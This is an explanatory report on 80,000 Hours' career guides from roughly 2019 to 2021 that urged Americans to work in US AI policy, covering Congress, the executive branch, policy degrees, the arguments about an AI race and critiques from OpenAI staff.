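# 80,000 Hours' guides to US policy careers, 2019 to 2021

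## What were the guides, and when did they appear?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches careers and gives free advice on how to do the most good with them. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others as much as possible. Around 2019 to 2021, it urged American readers to take jobs in the US government, especially jobs relevant to artificial intelligence.

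80,000 Hours gave advice on US policy careers mostly through long online guides. The central one is Niel Bowerman's article on US AI policy, from January 2019. It is the only one of the four texts covered here that dates from 2019 to 2021. Miles Brundage's guide to AI policy careers (2017) and a review of congressional staff work (2018) are older, and the guide to policy master's degrees reached the 80,000 Hours site only in 2023. This report includes these three as companions to Bowerman's article.

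### The organisation and its vocabulary

80,000 Hours has a longtermist outlook. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and longtermists worry a great deal about events that could wreck that future. The guides therefore often discuss advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war, although 80,000 Hours also recommended policy work on global health and animal welfare. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation with many of the same priorities.

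The guides rely heavily on the idea of career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that put a person in a better position to have an impact later. 80,000 Hours' *Building career capital* (2023) advises most people to spend their early career getting good at something useful, and usually not to try to have an impact right away. On this view, a junior post at the Department of Defense that has nothing to do with AI can be worth taking if it prepares someone for an AI post ten years later.

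80,000 Hours used the term "priority paths" for the few kinds of career it recommended most highly. AI governance and coordination is one of them, and Bowerman's 2019 article, now titled *Working in US AI policy*, treats work on US policy as a branch of that path.

Most of the jobs in question are in Congress or the executive branch. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* describes three kinds of congressional staffers who work on legislation. Personal staff work for one senator or representative, committee staff for a congressional committee, and leadership staff for party leaders such as the Speaker of the House. The executive branch is far larger, with some 2.3 million federal employees outside the Postal Service, about 370,000 of them in Washington. Most are career civil servants, who keep their jobs when the president changes. Above them is the Senior Executive Service (SES), made up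 of about 7,000 senior managers. Most of these managers have worked their way up from within, though political appointees may hold up to a tenth of the posts. At the top are about 4,000 political appointees. The president, the vice president or the heads of agencies choose them, and they usually leave with the administration. Many come from industry, universities or think tanks, which are research organisations outside government that study and propose policy. People often move between all these places over a career, and 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* gives this as one reason to get a credential that the more demanding employers will accept.

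### The guides of 2017 and 2018

Brundage was not on the staff of 80,000 Hours, but its team helped him with *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. He was a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was finishing a PhD at Arizona State University, and had worked on energy policy in Washington before he moved into AI. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, the first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin (2017) told listeners on 6 June 2017 that the guide had "recently launched". In the recorded interview he still calls it forthcoming, so it must have come out between the interview and the broadcast.

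Brundage defined AI policy broadly, as the analysis and practice of decisions about AI by society as a whole, including companies. He separated short-term issues, such as liability for driverless cars, from long-term issues, such as the safety of human-level AI, though he admitted that the line between them was not very solid. He estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work at the time dealt with highly capable future systems. Readers could choose among research, practice inside governments or companies, advocacy, and recruiting other people. The employers he suggested included DeepMind, OpenAI, research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the White House science office, a new United Nations centre on AI and the European Commission. He also suggested options for British readers, such as the Civil Service Fast Stream or a job with a member of Parliament.

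The guide is an insider's account and has no list of interviewees. Seventeen people commented on it before publication, and Brundage noted that they did not necessarily agree with all of it. Two of them, Bowerman and Richard Batty, also wrote or co-wrote later guides. An appendix has career advice from Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours' main funder.

Batty next wrote about government work. 80,000 Hours lists his career review "Policy-oriented government jobs" under October 2017, and *Congressional staffer*, which he wrote with Alex Mann, under May 2018 (Mann and Batty, 2018). The organisation's feed of narrated articles gives 17 May as the date *Congressional staffer* was first published, more than eight months before Bowerman's article.

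Mann and Batty spoke to four people: a serving staffer, someone who had interned in Congress, and two senior federal employees, one of them a former staffer. They also drew on written sources, chiefly two books about how Congress works, a study of staff networks in the House of Representatives, and a 2015 doctoral dissertation by Sara Hagedorn at the University of Colorado Boulder about staffers' role in policy. 80,000 Hours labelled the review a medium-depth investigation. It includes a warning that there is little evidence on the role staffers play in legislation and that its conclusions could change with more evidence, which seems about right given how few sources Mann and Batty used.

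### Bowerman's article of January 2019

Bowerman's article first appeared on 31 January 2019, according to the date 80,000 Hours (2019) gave the narrated version, and 80,000 Hours' archive confirms the month. Its title then began "The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy" and also mentioned how to do it. Wiblin had Bowerman introduce the article at the start of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with three people from OpenAI, and told listeners who might work on AI to take a look.

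This article has a much wider base than the congressional review. When 80,000 Hours announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, it said that the author had held multiple conversations with each of several groups:

- three senior US government officials
- three federal employees working on science and technology
- three congressional staffers
- several people who had advised the government from universities and nonprofits

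The people consulted also included research scientists at leading AI labs and in academia, and experts from foundations and nonprofits. The list gives roles but not names. That is understandable for serving officials, but it means readers can't check whether these people were typical of their offices or unusually sympathetic to the project.

The article's main addition to Brundage's guide was to choose among the places where important decisions might be made. Brundage had left that open. He listed Congress and the National Security Council alongside the United Nations, the European Commission and the big AI companies, and wrote that nobody could yet tell which would be the best place to carry out AI policy in the long run. He expected it to be years before the practice of long-term policy, as opposed to research on it, became especially critical. There were few good proposals to implement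 or promote, so he advised people with research experience to strongly consider doing research.

In the interview with Wiblin, he also said it would clearly help for countries to have some in-house experts who knew something about AI, and he thought this would be easy to do. But he doubted that anyone should rush to have governments lead on the longer-term issues, because that could contribute to the arms race everyone wanted to avoid.

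Bowerman's article is more or less a career guide to the most accessible options in the US government, written for US citizens. The summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the Forum is addressed to "a thoughtful American", ideally one who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. It notes in brackets that AI policy might still be a good option for people of other nationalities, but that some of the best long-term positions in the US would not be open to them.

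The narrower scope made more detailed advice possible. 80,000 Hours counts the top posts in the US government and estimates a reader's chances of reaching them, which Brundage could hardly have done for every government on his list. The drawback was that a large share of the movement's readers lived elsewhere and now had less guidance. One of them asked under the 80,000 Hours announcement whether similar work in the European Union might be valuable. The reply was that it probably would be, though few if any of the very top AI companies were based there apart from DeepMind, which Brexit was about to take out of the EU, and that British citizens might do better to focus on British policy.

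80,000 Hours also published other work on policy in this period besides Bowerman's article. Its archive of government and policy articles includes several career reviews from October 2021, including the first version of one on pandemic prevention and biosecurity. The case for US AI policy careers predates these reviews by more than two years.

### The master's guide

80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* came out on 31 August 2023. That date is consistent with the guide's tuition figures, which are for the 2022–23 academic year, and with a September 2023 newsletter post on career capital, in which 80,000 Hours called the guide recently published. The guide therefore cannot have led anyone to attend graduate school between 2019 and 2021.

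80,000 Hours adapted its guide to policy master's degrees from *US Policy Master's Degrees*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, and kept much of the text. The series' writers drew on several years of experience in Washington policy work, background reading, and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. 80,000 Hours changed "our personal experience" to the experience of "people working on policy in DC", and added that the adaptation did not imply the original authors' endorsement. Both versions still use "we" throughout. Where the 80,000 Hours version has "we know of at least 6 students" who bargained down their fees at one school, the knowledge probably came from the Washington practitioners, not 80,000 Hours' staff.

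The master's guide therefore draws on the most direct experience of the four texts, though it covers the narrowest subject. 80,000 Hours refers readers who need money for a degree to scholarships from Open Philanthropy, which also funds 80,000 Hours. The foundation was thus funding both some of the advice and some of the people who followed it.

### Revisions since first publication

All four pages are still online, but at least three have changed a good deal. The live version of Bowerman's article includes text from 2023, so it is not always reliable evidence of what 80,000 Hours thought in 2019.

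80,000 Hours revised that article in July 2023, and the Forum announcement preserves enough of the original to show what changed. In 2019, 80,000 Hours wanted people to work on policy relevant to the "long-term effects" of AI; it now adds AI's "potentially catastrophic risks". In 2019 it also said there was room for hundreds of people in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant areas of AI policy. It has since dropped "one day" and says there is "potentially" room. It used to say the best US positions were closed to foreigners, and now says they are much harder for foreigners to get.

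Other changes update facts. Giving Compass, a website for donors, reposted an excerpt from the earlier text that lists DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading labs working towards artificial general intelligence. The live page adds Anthropic. It also opens with a remark by President Biden from July 2023 and includes a Pentagon budget request for 2024. The current table of contents no longer includes a section of questions for further investigation, which was near the end in 2019. The main recommendation therefore dates from 2019, but the figures and the sense of urgency may not. 80,000 Hours now sends readers who want its current view to a November 2025 article, *The US AI policy landscape*, which is about where in Washington to work.

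80,000 Hours has revised the congressional review less heavily. The review is now titled *Congressional staffing*, includes a photograph of the 2023 State of the Union address, and mentions the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which did not exist in May 2018. But it still gives the federal budget as about $4 trillion, while the revised AI article gives $6.4 trillion.

Brundage's guide carries a notice that it is more than five years old and likely outdated, and that US citizens should start with Bowerman's article. Someone has updated the reading list, which includes a Forum post from 2022, but the text above it still includes Brundage's remark that OpenAI did not exist two years ago.

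## Why did 80,000 Hours want Americans to work on AI policy?

Bowerman argued, roughly, that advanced AI could turn out badly if its developers raced each other and neglected safety, and that the US government could contribute to such a race or prevent it. Bowerman thought the government would probably do better with more thoughtful people who understood AI and cared about its long-term effects, and that a capable American had a decent chance of reaching an influential post. 80,000 Hours included the points about the race and the government's role in its January 2019 summary. The reasoning about individual careers comes from the revised version of the full article, so some details may differ from what readers saw in 2019.

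### A race that nobody wants

80,000 Hours treats advanced AI as a coordination problem, a framing it took from an unpublished paper by Michael Page and colleagues. Suppose two companies expect huge rewards for being the first to build a very capable system. Each can go faster by moving money and people out of safety research. If only one does, the other falls behind. So both do it, and both end up with a more dangerous technology than they would have chosen. Bowerman worried about this "race to the bottom" on safety in 2019.

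Countries can fall into the same trap, even just because each wrongly thinks the other is racing. Ben Buchanan, who commented on the article, pointed out that a country that decides not to race also has to convince the other side of this, and states have often misread each other. In the good outcome that 80,000 Hours describes, the parties credibly commit in advance to share the benefits widely, so that coming second would hurt less.

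80,000 Hours argues that the US government matters to AI even though private companies do most of the advanced research. It expects governments to get involved whenever a technology changes society quickly, and it expects the US military to take an interest because the military has kept its lead for half a century largely by having better technology than its rivals. The federal budget, about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly equals the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. Unlike any company, the government can also tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and make firms put government contracts first.

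Most of this shows that the government is powerful, which few readers will have doubted. It is harder to show that the government will use its power on AI, because it could buy AI weapons from contractors, leave development to domestic firms and never acquire much expertise of its own. 80,000 Hours admits that the extent of government involvement is uncertain, and in its 2019 summary claims only that the government is likely to be a key actor "directly or indirectly". That hedge is sensible, since even a government that only buys AI decides what to buy and on what terms. But a career in Washington is less valuable if the government does little beyond that.

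### What one official can do

Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours could name a time when they had done a lot of good. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, and others that they had saved Americans hundreds of millions or moved billions to something more useful. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and concluded only that such officials feel they can sometimes have a large positive influence. Bowerman's list of interviewees does not appear to include people who achieved little in government, who might tell different stories.

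The officials also said they had done good more often by stopping harmful policies than by bringing about remarkably good ones. 80,000 Hours finds this encouraging because it gives an official more ways to be useful. It adds that elected politicians are generalists who rely on specialists to shape their priorities as well as carry out their decisions.

It then tries to measure influence in dollars. The method is to take the discretionary budget, which is the part of federal spending that Congress sets each year, and divide it by the number of people at each level of seniority. In the text, 80,000 Hours says that it divides $1.2 trillion. But the amounts in its table match $1.7 trillion, which a footnote gives as the figure for 2022. It looks as if someone updated the table and forgot the sentence above it. The results with both budgets are:

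| Group | Number of people | Per person, $1.2 trillion budget | Per person, $1.7 trillion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees outside the Postal Service | 2.3 million | $520,000 | $700,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $100 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $300 million | $425 million |

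The choice of budget changes the results by about 40%, which hardly matters for an estimate this rough. A bigger problem is that every row divides up the same money, but an appointee, the SES manager below and the employee below that can't all control the same dollar. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this, calling the method more of an upper bound. It guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones. Congress also decides what much of the money is for before any official handles it. So the table makes it plausible that some senior officials have a great deal of influence, but it can't show how much any of them has. The table is even less relevant to AI, where the most valuable acts might cost almost nothing, such as 80,000 Hours' own example of negotiating an agreement to avoid a race.

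### The odds of getting there

Large budgets at the top of government matter little to readers who will never reach those jobs. 80,000 Hours estimates that a federal employee in Washington will on average spend 6% of a career in the SES, using a model it calls very simplistic, in which the SES promotes only from Washington. Its other figures suggest a lower number. If everyone started at the bottom and worked for the same number of years, the average share of a career spent in the SES would equal the SES's share of the workforce. With 7,000 SES posts and 370,000 Washington employees, that is about 1.9%. Adding all 4,000 political appointees raises it only to 3%. Perhaps Bowerman left out employees who stay briefly or never seek promotion, but readers can't tell because 80,000 Hours doesn't show its working.

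80,000 Hours infers from the 6% figure that its average reader would have a better than 6% chance of reaching the SES. The inference is valid because nobody spends a whole career in the SES, so the share of people who reach it must be higher than the average share of career time spent there. If those who reached it spent a quarter of their careers there, a 6% average would mean that 24% of employees reached it, and a 1.9% average would mean about 8%. These are odds for the SES as a whole, and most of its posts have nothing to do with AI. 80,000 Hours notes that the same is true of the political appointments.

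80,000 Hours expected graduates of top law and policy schools to do better than average. It had collected no data on this and relied on received wisdom in Washington. One person reported that officials joke awkwardly that a Yale Law graduate will probably be their boss one day. 80,000 Hours did have earlier estimates that graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools had between a 1 in 8 and a 1 in 12 chance of winning a seat in Congress if they tried. Those odds are strikingly high, but people who run for Congress are an unusual group, and winning an election is not much like rising through a bureaucracy.

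80,000 Hours also thinks government jobs are easier to get than equally influential jobs in industry. It compares them with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Competition for well-paid jobs is fierce because almost everyone would like more money, but far fewer people have a strong personal reason to want a say over a government budget. This argument has some merit, although Washington has always had plenty of people who want power for its own sake.

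### Why hundreds of people

80,000 Hours also argued that the government lacked people who understood AI. Senior staff in governments and at leading AI labs told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find experienced AI talent. At every conference on national security and technology that its own staff attended, speakers complained about the government's lack of expertise. 80,000 Hours conceded that much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers rather than policy graduates with some technical knowledge, but reported that employers seemed to want both.

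In 2019, 80,000 Hours saw room for "hundreds of people", and the live article includes a calculation supporting that figure. At least 20 senior offices will probably be involved in policy on advanced AI, so it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who know the subject. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, producing 20 of them takes about 200 entrants.

The arithmetic is fine, but the inputs are guesses. 80,000 Hours gives no source for the 10%, and at 5% the answer would be 400. The calculation also counts everyone who reaches a senior role at some point, but the need is for people who hold one when decisions are made. If 20 people each spent a quarter of their careers in senior posts, and those years were spread evenly, only about five would be in post at any one time, and 200 would be too low. But 80,000 Hours also warns that the calculation ignores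 what else these people could do with their careers, and that each extra entrant adds less value than the last. So the estimate is a decent reason to think that a handful of specialists would be too few, but not a basis for deciding whether the two-hundredth person should apply.

80,000 Hours thinks that someone who never got to work on AI would still have a reasonable career. An official in the national security agencies could work on biological risks or on preventing war between great powers. People in government also learn management and other skills that are useful elsewhere, and many later employers respect government experience, though often less than an entry-level job at a top consulting firm. This fallback matters a lot to the argument, because 80,000 Hours expects most people who try the main plan to have little effect on AI.

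### Why start years before the decisions

In 2019 there was little US policy on advanced AI to work on. Bowerman wanted people to start anyway, mainly because of what 80,000 Hours calls path dependencies, meaning early choices that limit later ones. For instance, if officials get used to thinking of AI as a race with China, they may find it hard to change their approach once the systems are much more powerful. 80,000 Hours suggests that the most valuable contribution may be to spot path dependencies early, since by the time they are obvious it is often too late. Someone already working on foreign investment rules or visas for AI researchers is better placed to do that than someone who arrives during a crisis.

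There are also practical reasons. Reaching a senior position in government takes a long time, and nobody knows which agency will be in charge of AI. People who work on today's smaller AI issues can build trust with other officials before harder ones arise. In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours makes a similar case using the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

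This reasoning depends on timing more than the rest does. A plan that takes 15 or 20 years to work makes sense if the key decisions are 30 years away, but not if they are five years away. A footnote to the live article cites a median expert estimate of 122 years until the automation of all human jobs, an odd figure to keep in a revision that otherwise added urgency. 80,000 Hours mentions a faster route, rising through universities or think tanks and then winning a political appointment, but describes it as extremely competitive.

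### The article's own doubts

80,000 Hours thinks that the median person who works on AI policy will have little social impact. To have a large effect, a person has to be in the right part of government at the right time, with the right expertise and the foresight to act well. AI also has to have large upsides or downsides, international coordination has to be possible but not so easy that it would happen anyway, and there have to be moments when a decision has lasting consequences. Even if these six conditions were independent and each had a two-thirds chance, all six would hold only about 9% of the time. *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), also from 80,000 Hours, gives the same warning in its title.

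80,000 Hours recommends the path anyway because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than a good chance of a modest one. That is reasonable in principle, but 80,000 Hours never estimates how large the benefit would be, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust. It also admits that it doesn't know how far extra concern for the long-term future would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. This seems to be the weakest point in the case, because if such concern doesn't help much, a reader who wins a senior post has mostly displaced someone who would have done about as well.

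International coordination has a mixed record. 80,000 Hours points out that three decades of climate talks have not stopped global emissions from rising, while the Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, sharply cut the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Coordinating on AI could be easier if only a few governments and companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, or harder because being ahead is so valuable.

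80,000 Hours thinks moments with lasting consequences are most plausible if artificial general intelligence arrives suddenly or unexpectedly. It takes the term from OpenAI's charter, which defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. As a caution, it cites the industrial revolution, which was as strong a candidate for a turning point as any in history, but a smart and motivated person living through it might have had no idea how to make it go better.

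Brundage doubted that AI would arrive so suddenly. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from February 2019, he said the evidence increasingly pointed to a "more sort of gradual world". He also called the distinction between short-term and long-term issues "super overblown", and said he was guilty of spreading it in an article for 80,000 Hours. Gradual progress weakens Bowerman's case by leaving fewer dramatic turning points to wait for, but strengthens it by making work on present-day policy more useful in itself.

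Some readers could also work at a top AI lab, and 80,000 Hours generally recommends a policy job there over a similarly senior one in Washington, because the labs have more effect on AI in the near term and fewer senior people sharing that influence. Lab staff also spend more of their time on AI, whereas an official may spend years on unrelated issues to earn promotion. 80,000 Hours also expects that people could move from a lab into government fairly easily.

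People who work on AI policy could also do harm. Even with the best intentions, an official might push for government involvement that could speed up the race it was meant to slow. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to guard confidential information, be honest and avoid "scheming of any sort". It adds that an official with ties to a small community such as effective altruism can damage the reputation of everyone else in it. Its later career review, *AI policy in the US government*, lists a higher risk of accidental harm than in most other AI governance paths. 80,000 Hours gives no estimate of these risks. If harm is about as likely as benefit, a high-stakes career is not obviously a good bet, so the expected-value argument needs a reason to think readers will do more good than harm.

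### Jack Clark's criticism

About two weeks after the article came out, Wiblin asked three OpenAI staff on the 80,000 Hours podcast what they thought of it. Brundage, who had by then joined OpenAI, agreed that the path could have very high expected value, but said it could also be "a disaster and a huge waste of time". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought Bowerman might have underestimated the value of deep skill in particular government fields, above all defence and intelligence. Defence and intelligence agencies had underinvested in technology for years and were determined to catch up. Clark saw this as an opening for people who would argue for safety and coordination, and he wanted more of them to take it, even where the work conflicted with their personal ethics.

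Earlier in the conversation, Clark had explained why he thought the AI community should talk to the military. If the community treated the military as an adversary, the military might not listen to its safety advice. He imagined the US and China building swarms of autonomous drones in the South China Sea, where he thought an arms race could take hold. He accepted that useful information might leak to the military in the process of talking to it.

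At the end of the 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin put the criticism to Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson, the organisation's head of advising. Bowerman basically agreed. He said "a lot of the ballgame" in the US was in national security, and he expected the armed forces and intelligence agencies to set many of the precedents. In Britain, he said, the Ministry of Defence has less power within government, and people might do better in the Cabinet Office or the Government Office for Science. That explains why the emphasis should differ between countries, but not why his article had given defence so little attention. The live version has a passage on AI and national security. 80,000 Hours lists the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies among the places to work, but advises against enlisting as a way in.

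Clark also surprised Wiblin by saying that he would mostly encourage people to choose the US government over OpenAI. He said OpenAI already had a fair amount of internal agreement on the big decisions, while the government had little knowledge of AI and no settled view. He thought "hundreds more" informed people there would make a dramatic difference to his own team's work. Officials who already understood AI would make Clark's job easier, so he had an interest in giving this advice, but it steered potential recruits away from OpenAI.

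Bowerman agreed that many more people should go into government to think about AI from a long-term perspective. Hutchinson added that government had far more roles than the few nonprofits in the field. She said 80,000 Hours might sound less keen on government partly because it was harder to map, and that people who tried different parts of it would produce useful information for others who followed.

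This is hard to reconcile with the advice to prefer a job at an AI lab, which is still in the live article. The two can be consistent because the labs had only a few policy jobs. Someone with a choice of offers might do best at a lab, while most of the several hundred people 80,000 Hours wanted would have to work elsewhere. But Clark was discussing where an extra person would make the most difference, and 80,000 Hours' own view that government is more neglected than the labs supports him.

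### What changed in 2023

The revision kept the core of the argument, and the summary's sentences about a race to the bottom and about the government as a likely key actor are the same in both versions. Most of the changes, like the added mention of catastrophic risks, make the problem sound more immediate. In an older excerpt on the Giving Compass site, 80,000 Hours remarked that governments had shown little sign of engaging with speculative, long-term risks. By 2023, it had replaced that remark with the observation that many political leaders wanted to regulate AI. It also now suggests that readers may gain from early jobs that deal directly with AI or other emerging technology, though it still accepts unrelated work as preparation.

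80,000 Hours became a little more cautious about the odds of success. In 2019 it said there was "a chance" that the path would lead to little social impact, and in 2023 it said there was "a significant chance". It became less discouraging to foreigners, though, and the live article mentions the prospect of becoming a US citizen as one reason they might still consider the path.

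## Which routes into Washington did the guides recommend?

80,000 Hours wanted several hundred Americans to work on AI policy. Its guides describe three main ways to start: a job in Congress, a graduate degree, or a policy fellowship (a funded, fixed-term placement in a government office or think tank). The advice on Congress came first, in Mann and Batty's 2018 review.

### The case for working in Congress

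Members of Congress vote on far more subjects than they can study, so their staff do much of the work. Staffers draft bills, advise on votes, help choose who testifies at hearings and write the questions. 80,000 Hours quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff did 95% of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating bills.

Mann and Batty describe how Julie Chon, a former banker on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee, found two finance experts after the 2008 financial crisis to brief senators and staff on the dangers of derivatives. The committee's first draft of a reform bill had a strong section on derivatives, and Congress included tough rules on them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A government scientist told another staffer, Tim Westmoreland, about an outbreak of deadly pneumonia, and Westmoreland organised the first congressional hearing on AIDS in 1982. These stories show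 that a staffer can matter a great deal, but they come mostly from books about Congress, and writers had little reason to include staffers who changed nothing.

Mann and Batty drew on Hagedorn's dissertation for evidence on ordinary staffers. Hagedorn concluded that even the most junior staff help develop ideas and present them to their boss. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that Hagedorn counted any influence on any policy, however small, and interviewed only staffers, who may overrate their own influence. The interviewees also worked in personal offices, while Mann and Batty mainly want readers to end up on committees.

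Government employees interviewed for the review described several occasions when a single staffer on an appropriations committee, which decides how much federal agencies can spend, had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. One senior official thought that adding $100 million to excellent government programmes did as much good as moving $50 million to similar work outside government. 80,000 Hours concludes that a well-placed committee staffer may do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes in a field. It guesses that committee staffers influence more money than programme officers at foundations, who might influence $10–20 million a year, or the most successful quantitative traders, who make about $10 million.

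That comparison overstates staffers' impact. The figures for traders and foundations are annual, but the $100 million changes were memorable events, and four interviews can't show how often such changes happen. Appropriators also work within a total, so more money for one programme usually means less for another. In that case, the staffer does good only if the programme that gains money is better than the one that loses it.

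### What lobbyists' earnings can show

Mann and Batty had no direct measure of staffers' influence, so they looked at lobbyists who used to work in government. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues had compared opposing sides in lobbying contests and found that the side with more of these lobbyists won 63% of the time. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen had found that when a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year each. The fall was sudden and lasting, so it probably wasn't part of an earlier decline.

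80,000 Hours infers from this that former staffers are influential because of relationships they built in Congress. Current staffers have those relationships too, so they should have similar or greater influence.

This step is shaky. Revenue measures what clients will pay for, which could be a meeting or early news of a bill as well as a change in the law. If a lobbyist earns less after the senator leaves, much of the power was presumably the senator's. A staffer can use that power only for things the senator will accept, which may not include preparing for advanced AI. The average lobbyist also kept about three-quarters of the revenue after the senator left, so the link to one senator was only part of what clients were buying. Sides that hire former officials may also have more money or an easier case, which could help explain the 63%.

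Two findings in the notes deserve more attention than Mann and Batty gave them. Lobbyists' revenue fell substantially if their old boss had served on one of three powerful committees (Senate Finance, Senate Appropriations or House Ways and Means), but the researchers found no significant effect for other lobbyists. In Baumgartner's study, sides with more high-level allies in government, such as the White House or party leaders, won 78% of the time, compared with 60% for sides with more mid-level allies. Together these results are decent evidence that it matters whom a staffer works for, though only weak evidence that staffers in general are powerful.

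### Committees first, the executive branch later

That fits the review's main practical advice, to aim for a committee. Committees do most of the negotiating and drafting, and they write the budget legislation for the agencies they oversee. Their staff also specialise more than personal staff, who spend much of their time on letters and calls from constituents.

Mann and Batty listed committees relevant to all of 80,000 Hours' main concerns, including Appropriations, Armed Services, Intelligence, Senate Commerce and House Science. 80,000 Hours later added others for AI, such as House Energy and Commerce and both chambers' Judiciary committees. In its newer career review, 80,000 Hours describes Senate Commerce as particularly active on AI and thinks people underrate Appropriations. It also warns that the House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name mostly deals with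 copyright and patents.

Few people start on a committee. New graduates usually start in a member's personal office, where they do administrative work and answer constituents for a year or two before moving on to legislation. One former intern told Mann and Batty that much of the job was opening mail, so that more senior staff wouldn't be exposed if a letter contained anthrax. The alternative is to build expertise elsewhere and join at a higher level. Pay rises considerably with seniority. In 2013, a legislative correspondent in the House earned about $39,000 on average, and a professional staff member on a House committee earned about $92,000.

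80,000 Hours advised most readers to aim for the executive branch in the long run, because it seems to have more high-impact senior posts. 80,000 Hours considered Congress a good place to learn how government works and meet people who could help later. George Tenet, for example, began as a legislative assistant and became Director of Central Intelligence.

In its AI article, 80,000 Hours guesses that political appointees will have the most influence over AI policy, and considers the Senior Executive Service (SES) a useful step towards an appointment. About 1,200 appointees need the Senate's approval. The most junior appointees fill about 1,500 "Schedule C" posts and include schedulers and confidential assistants as well as policy experts. Competition is fierce. Just after Barack Obama won the 2008 election, 253,000 people sent in résumés, or about 60 for each of the roughly 4,000 appointments.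 Young people who get appointed have usually worked on the campaign or already know someone senior. Serving one party's president also tends to rule a person out of the other party's administrations.

### House or Senate, majority or minority

Mann and Batty thought the Senate was probably a better place to work than the House, but left open how much better. The preference is reasonable because senators sit on about twice as many committees as representatives, and nearly every senator in the majority party chairs at least one subcommittee. Senators' personal offices are also about three times as large, so staff can specialise more. A House staffer may have to cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology at once, for a boss who faces voters every two years. But promotion is faster in the House, where moving from the front desk to a legislative job takes two or three years, compared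 with three to five in the Senate.

The majority party controls the committee chairs and decides which bills come to a vote. Staff in the minority have a better chance of getting something done in the Senate, where a single member can hold up business, and on issues that don't divide the parties. They can also prepare bills for when their party wins a majority.

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours reduced all this to three rules of thumb: the Senate usually matters more than the House, committees more than personal offices, and the majority more than the minority. The rules can conflict, for example when someone must choose between a House committee's majority staff and the office of a senator in the minority party. In such cases, 80,000 Hours sensibly advises talking to current or former staff, because so much depends on the particular office.

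People who need long stretches of quiet work, want to become experts in one subject, or find it draining to build alliances with people they dislike will probably be unhappy working in Congress, and unhappy staffers are rarely effective. Twelve-hour days are common, and staffers can lose their jobs after an election. The formal barriers are low, though. Most offices don't care what subject a candidate studied, few jobs require a security clearance, and permanent residents can hold most positions.

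### Seven routes, and which degree to get

In the AI article, 80,000 Hours ranks seven ways to begin a career:

1. Work on policy or machine learning at a top AI lab.
2. Win a prestigious fellowship that comes with a government job.
3. Take a postgraduate course with plenty of room for research on advanced AI policy.
4. Join a think tank, preferably in Washington.
5. Intern and then work in Congress, aiming for a relevant committee.
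6. Get a prestigious master's or law degree, then a federal job.
7. Do contract work for DARPA or IARPA, the research agencies for defence and intelligence, whose programme managers often run projects of $10 million a year or more.

This is the list as revised in 2023. 80,000 Hours' 2019 Forum announcement, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, does not include it, so the original order may have been different. 80,000 Hours calls the order highly uncertain and says it depends on the person. It advises more firmly against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, because promotion from the bottom is so slow.

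For degrees, 80,000 Hours suggested law at Yale or Harvard, a master's in security studies, public policy or international relations at a top policy school, or a master's in machine learning. Three weeks after the article came out, Griffes (2019) posted the question *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody answered it publicly. Roxanne Heston, a student on Georgetown's security studies course, had already talked to Griffes privately and offered to advise others. A public policy graduate from King's College London had enjoyed the course and learned a lot about research methods, but had then joined the British civil service, which didn't require the degree. The degree had raised the graduate's starting point by perhaps one pay grade, and the civil service might have paid for the course.

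80,000 Hours answered this question properly only in its 2023 guide to policy master's degrees, which treats a policy master's as the default. The degree is shorter and usually cheaper than law school or a PhD, and many executive-branch and think-tank jobs call for a graduate degree. 80,000 Hours advises most people to work for one to three years first, and the average student is about 26. Working first lets people find out whether they want a policy career before they pay for the degree, and the experience helps with admission and financial aid.

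80,000 Hours estimates that top schools accept 15–50% of applicants and less competitive ones up to about 80%, though most schools don't publish reliable figures. Tuition at the top schools is about $31,000–66,000 a year, or $62,000–132,000 for the usual two years. Many students pay much less, and Princeton charges no tuition.

### Prestige against location

In 2018, 80,000 Hours told readers to choose the most prestigious course they could get into, ideally in or near Washington. By 2023, it said that a less competitive Washington school, such as George Washington University, can be a better choice than a higher-ranked one elsewhere, mainly because students in Washington can work in policy while they study. Georgetown's master's in security studies, which 80,000 Hours makes its top suggestion for many readers, has only evening classes. An estimated 80% or more of its students have a job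 or internship, while very few students at Harvard's Kennedy School work full-time.

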